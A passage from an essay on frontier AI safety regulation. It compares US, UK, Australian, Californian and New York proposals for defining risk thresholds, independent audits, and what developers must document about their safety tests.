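Published criteria would also have limited use without enough reviewers to apply them. The US government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

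Some members of Congress want to put more of this into law. De Mooy discusses the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. Independent audits would address the complaint that developers judge themselves, but auditors would still need a standard to apply.

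### British MPs ask who sets the limits

Britain has a well-funded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law that requires developers to cooperate with it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those with unacceptable risks.

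In November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that the companies used different safety thresholds and that each judged whether its own systems met them.

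The committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The first was the lack of definitions for unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others included the lack of independent checks on developers' claims and of compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use. The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session that would make developers substantiate their claims and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

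The committee wants to separate three jobs that developers now largely do themselves. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. A new regulator would enforce the limits and could require independent verification, pause risky training and prohibit release.

This division would be better than letting each company choose its own threshold, because no laboratory test can determine how much risk society should accept. But ministers could avoid the decision by writing "unacceptable risk" into the law without defining it. The new regulator would then have to choose the threshold or leave it to the companies again.

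The government has not yet committed to that division. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risk. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

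Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. An Australian parliamentary committee has since recommended placing evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Evaluators with this access could find out how many attempts a model had at each task without waiting for the company to write it down.

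### Should the law define its terms?

Legislators have good reason to use open-ended words, because specific tests written into law might be obsolete before the first lawsuit. Even the clearest fixed number in the state laws, the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a "frontier model", may become outdated. Computing power is easy to measure and known before training, but De Mooy points out that more efficient methods can make a smaller model just as capable, and that cheap changes after training can add new abilities. California's legislators seem to have expected this, because they told a state department to review the definition every year.

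Fixed requirements can also encourage token compliance. If the law named five tests, a developer would have little reason to run a sixth, and could train its model to do well on the five. If the law instead uses a word such as "appropriate", a regulator can object when a developer ignores an obvious danger that isn't on a list. For this reason, the European drafters asked readers to interpret the code according to its purpose. They also allowed companies to use other methods that are at least as safe.

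*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Singer and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

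Verification is still underdeveloped. SB 53 does not let the state test a model or demand the full records behind a published summary, although the Attorney General could seek records in a lawsuit. The law does protect employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations. This could be one of its strongest checks, because such an employee may know a published description is false. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

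They also list how much detail frameworks need among the choices California has yet to make. More than a year after the law passed, developers can't be sure how much is enough. Nuclear reviewers spent far longer on the same question. New York and Illinois have drawn on California's approach, so other states could adopt what California decides.

Until there is an answer, vague terms favour the developer when a regulator wants to reject its framework. Suppose the New York Attorney General sues over a framework that says only that the company tests models "rigorously, using industry methods". The company can show that its competitors' frameworks are equally short. It can also argue that the legislature would have required more detail if it had wanted it, and point out that the legislature removed a clause on replication. The Attorney General might still win, but a cautious official would probably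 reserve lawsuits for companies that had published nothing.

Vague terms can hurt developers too. A regulator could accept a short description from one company and reject a similar one from another, and neither would know why. A small developer that can't afford many lawyers may find this harder to deal with than a strict rule.

A regulator can avoid much of this by letting developers choose their methods but specifying what they must record about them. For a test, the minimum could be the model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the treatment of refusals. This list would not become outdated whenever someone invented a better test, and it would have exposed the gaps in the short description above. A reviewer would know what the developer had done, but would still have to judge the test, because a developer could complete every item for a badly chosen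 one. The list also would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

Two New York State Senate bills would move the state in this direction. One, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The other would have an outside verifier report every year on whether each large developer had followed its framework and whether its redactions were lawful. The verifier would also identify where the framework needs more "clarity and detail" for anyone to assess compliance. That would make vague promises less attractive, because a company that wrote "appropriate methods" to avoid being found in breach would have to explain the phrase to the verifier each year.
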